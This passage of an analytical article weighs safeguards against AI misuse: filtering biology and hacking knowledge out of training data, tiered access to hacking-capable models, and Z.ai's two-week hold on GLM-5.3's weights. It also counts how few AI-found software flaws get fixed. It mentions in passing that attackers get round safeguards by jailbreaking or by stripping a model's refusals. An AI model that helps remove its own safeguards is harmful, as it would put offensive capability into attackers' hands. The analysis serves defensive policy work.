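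The experiment has several limitations. The models were small and far from the best of their size. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related science left in the training data. The questions test knowledge rather than laboratory skill. O'Brien and colleagues note that some leading developers had mentioned filtering their own data but had not given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

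Filtering would probably do much less against hacking. The same programming knowledge helps people write software, repair it and attack it, so a filter that removed enough to hinder attackers would ruin the model for programmers. A model can also learn to hack through practice rather than from the text it is trained on. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM's ability to build attacks rose far more than Z.ai had intended, because later training rewarded it on simulated tasks.

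Filtering by one developer also protects nobody if attackers can download an equally good unfiltered model. Attackers are worse off only when every comparable open-weight model lacks the filtered knowledge. Unfiltered models that people have already downloaded will stay in circulation, but they will fall behind as newer models improve.

### What a two-week delay can achieve

Developers who intend to publish a model's weights can still give defenders a head start. In August 2026, for example, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safety controls. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. Z.ai also sold access to the model through its own service, so the delay applied only to the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for their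 most capable hacking models and have set no end date for this requirement.

At Commey's illustrative rates, about 96% of sophisticated adversaries and 97% of defenders would still have no substitute after two weeks. A short delay therefore makes nearly everyone wait, and it favours defenders only if they can use the model first. Z.ai's partners could use its model first, and the company says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in Linux and other widely used software.

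Finding flaws is faster than fixing them. Todd cites Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who analyzed 26,153 findings that Anthropic had reported. Only 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 202 as fixed. That is less than 1% of the findings and about 7% of those in the ledger. Glasswing members found a separate 129,000 flaws, and fewer than half of the members surveyed disclosed how many they had fixed. Six months into Glasswing, Anthropic conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

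If defenders can repair 2% of the remaining serious flaws each week, they would repair only about 4% in two weeks. They would repair about 29% in the four months or so that it took an open-weight model to match Mythos Preview at building attacks.

The delay could still be worthwhile if defenders choose well which flaws to fix first, because attackers use very few of the flaws that exist. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic or Glasswing members. Attackers care about which systems they can reach and what they can earn. If defenders could predict the likely targets, two weeks might be long enough to repair some of the worst flaws in a browser that updates itself, but it would do little for a water company that has to schedule a shutdown before it can update anything.

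The more basic purpose of testing the model for two weeks is to find out whether releasing it would be a mistake. Z.ai gave the length of the delay when it announced the model, so it probably expected to release it whatever the tests found. Strengthening the safeguards during that time mainly affects people who don't remove them, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release.

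### Who pays for each measure

| Measure | Ordinary users | Verified professionals | Developers | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | Weaker answers to some requests | Applications, waiting and security requirements | Vetting and monitoring | No full access without a jailbreak or a verified account |
| Filtering the training data | No measured loss outside biology | Biologists may have to supply missing text | Less than 1% more computing in one experiment | Have to find the missing knowledge or a model that has it |
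| Two-week delay | A short wait for the weights | The same wait, unless they are partners | Two weeks' delay in publishing | A short wait for the weights |

Tiered access moves much of the burden from the public to professionals, who gain the most from the less restricted model and can often treat the paperwork as a business expense. It also has some less visible drawbacks for everyone else. For example, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days to help detect misuse, which reduces privacy even for businesses with no interest in hacking.

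Filtering training data hinders attackers more, relative to ordinary users, than any other method does, at least in biology. Most people never ask about the removed material, and an attacker can't recover it just by removing the model's refusals. Filtering is also cheap enough that competition shouldn't prevent a developer from doing it.

Hacking is different because customers want the ability. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities and promoted this as a benefit to defenders. A developer that left the ability out would lose security companies as customers, and probably many programmers too. An open-weight developer can therefore delay attackers, but it can't easily impose a lasting loss on them without imposing the same loss on its customers.
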